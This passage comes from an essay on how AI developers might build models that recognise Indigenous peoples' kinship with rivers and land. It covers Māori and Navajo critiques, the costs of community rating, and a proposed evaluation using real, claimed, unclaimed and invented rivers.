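Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori expert on data sovereignty, told Mongabay that treating kaitiakitanga and hózhó as equivalent units of comparison was an expression of colonialism, because what is specific to each gets lost. He also objected to engineers from outside these communities writing ethical frameworks for Indigenous data. The comparison seems defensible, since people can compare two ideas without equating them, but an error in the earlier preprint by Ray (2024), which describes the palawa-trawlwoolway woman Abdilla as a Torres Strait Islander, supports Taiuru's worry about lost detail. Ray and Ray accept that their proposals remain theoretical until the communities have validated, criticised or refined them.

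Nicole Horseherder, a Navajo activist who has spent years protecting water from industrial use, doubts that anyone could translate such knowledge into AI. She told Mongabay that AI might provide information about Indigenous communities but "will never be an extension of our existence". A developer can accept this and still try to build a model that gives accurate information and refers people elsewhere when appropriate.

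### What a developer would have to do

A developer that took the idea seriously would combine several routes, since each covers something the others miss.

| Stage | Work | Main cost | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Ask who is related to the water and land the project will use | Delay, or a different site or size | Did any answer change the plan? |
| Writing principles | Add a general rule, with difficult examples worked out with named peoples | Months of meetings | Do those people and the developer's staff draw the same conclusions from the text? |
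| Training | Have a river's people judge answers about it, and keep their ratings out of the general pool | Their time | Does the model behave as well on rivers it wasn't trained on? |
| Use | Look up current local sources before planning anything | Slower answers and a register to maintain | If the source changes, does the answer? |
| After release | Let named people correct answers or suspend them | Some of the company's control | How long does a correction take? |

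A large company could probably afford to pay people to judge a model's answers, but many tribes would have better uses for the time. If three people each judged 2,000 pairs of answers about one river, at five minutes a pair, the work would take 500 hours and cost $50,000 at $100 an hour. For the iwi's office, which also has to respond to consent applications, that is three months of one person's full-time work. Repeating the exercise with all 575 US tribes would take 287,500 hours and cost almost $29 million. It makes more sense to work closely with a few peoples who want to take part, teach the model the general habit of finding out who has a duty, and rely on local sources for the rest.

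Developers already measure whether models follow their specifications. OpenAI tested its models against an earlier version of its Model Spec and found that compliance rose from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking. An overall score like this is almost no evidence of whether a model follows a rarely used principle. If one test question in 500 concerned kinship, a model that always got it wrong would lose only 0.2 percentage points, so the principle needs a separate test.

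One such test would make the same diversion request about four kinds of river: one with legal representatives (such as the Whanganui), one whose people have published a claim that the law ignores, one with no record of anyone claiming kinship with it, and one that the testers invented. A good model names the right people for the first, reports the claim on the second, asks who lives or used to live along the third, and finds no kin for the fourth. The invented river matters because a model could pass the first two cases by describing every river as an Indigenous people's ancestor. Testers should also ask the model to leave the hapū out of its report and, separately, to find a burial ground from old maps.

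The river's people should judge the answers about it without knowing which model wrote them. The testers should also keep some rivers out of training. If the model raises the issue 80 per cent of the time for the rivers it was trained on and 20 per cent for the others, it has memorised some names instead of learning a general habit.

Even if the modified model gives good answers, they might not change what engineers build. A developer could test this by randomly giving half the engineers at several companies the modified model and the other half the ordinary one, then recording how many spoke to the river's people before choosing a route and how often the route changed. Because water projects take years, the developer would learn how many engineers had those conversations long before learning how often routes changed.
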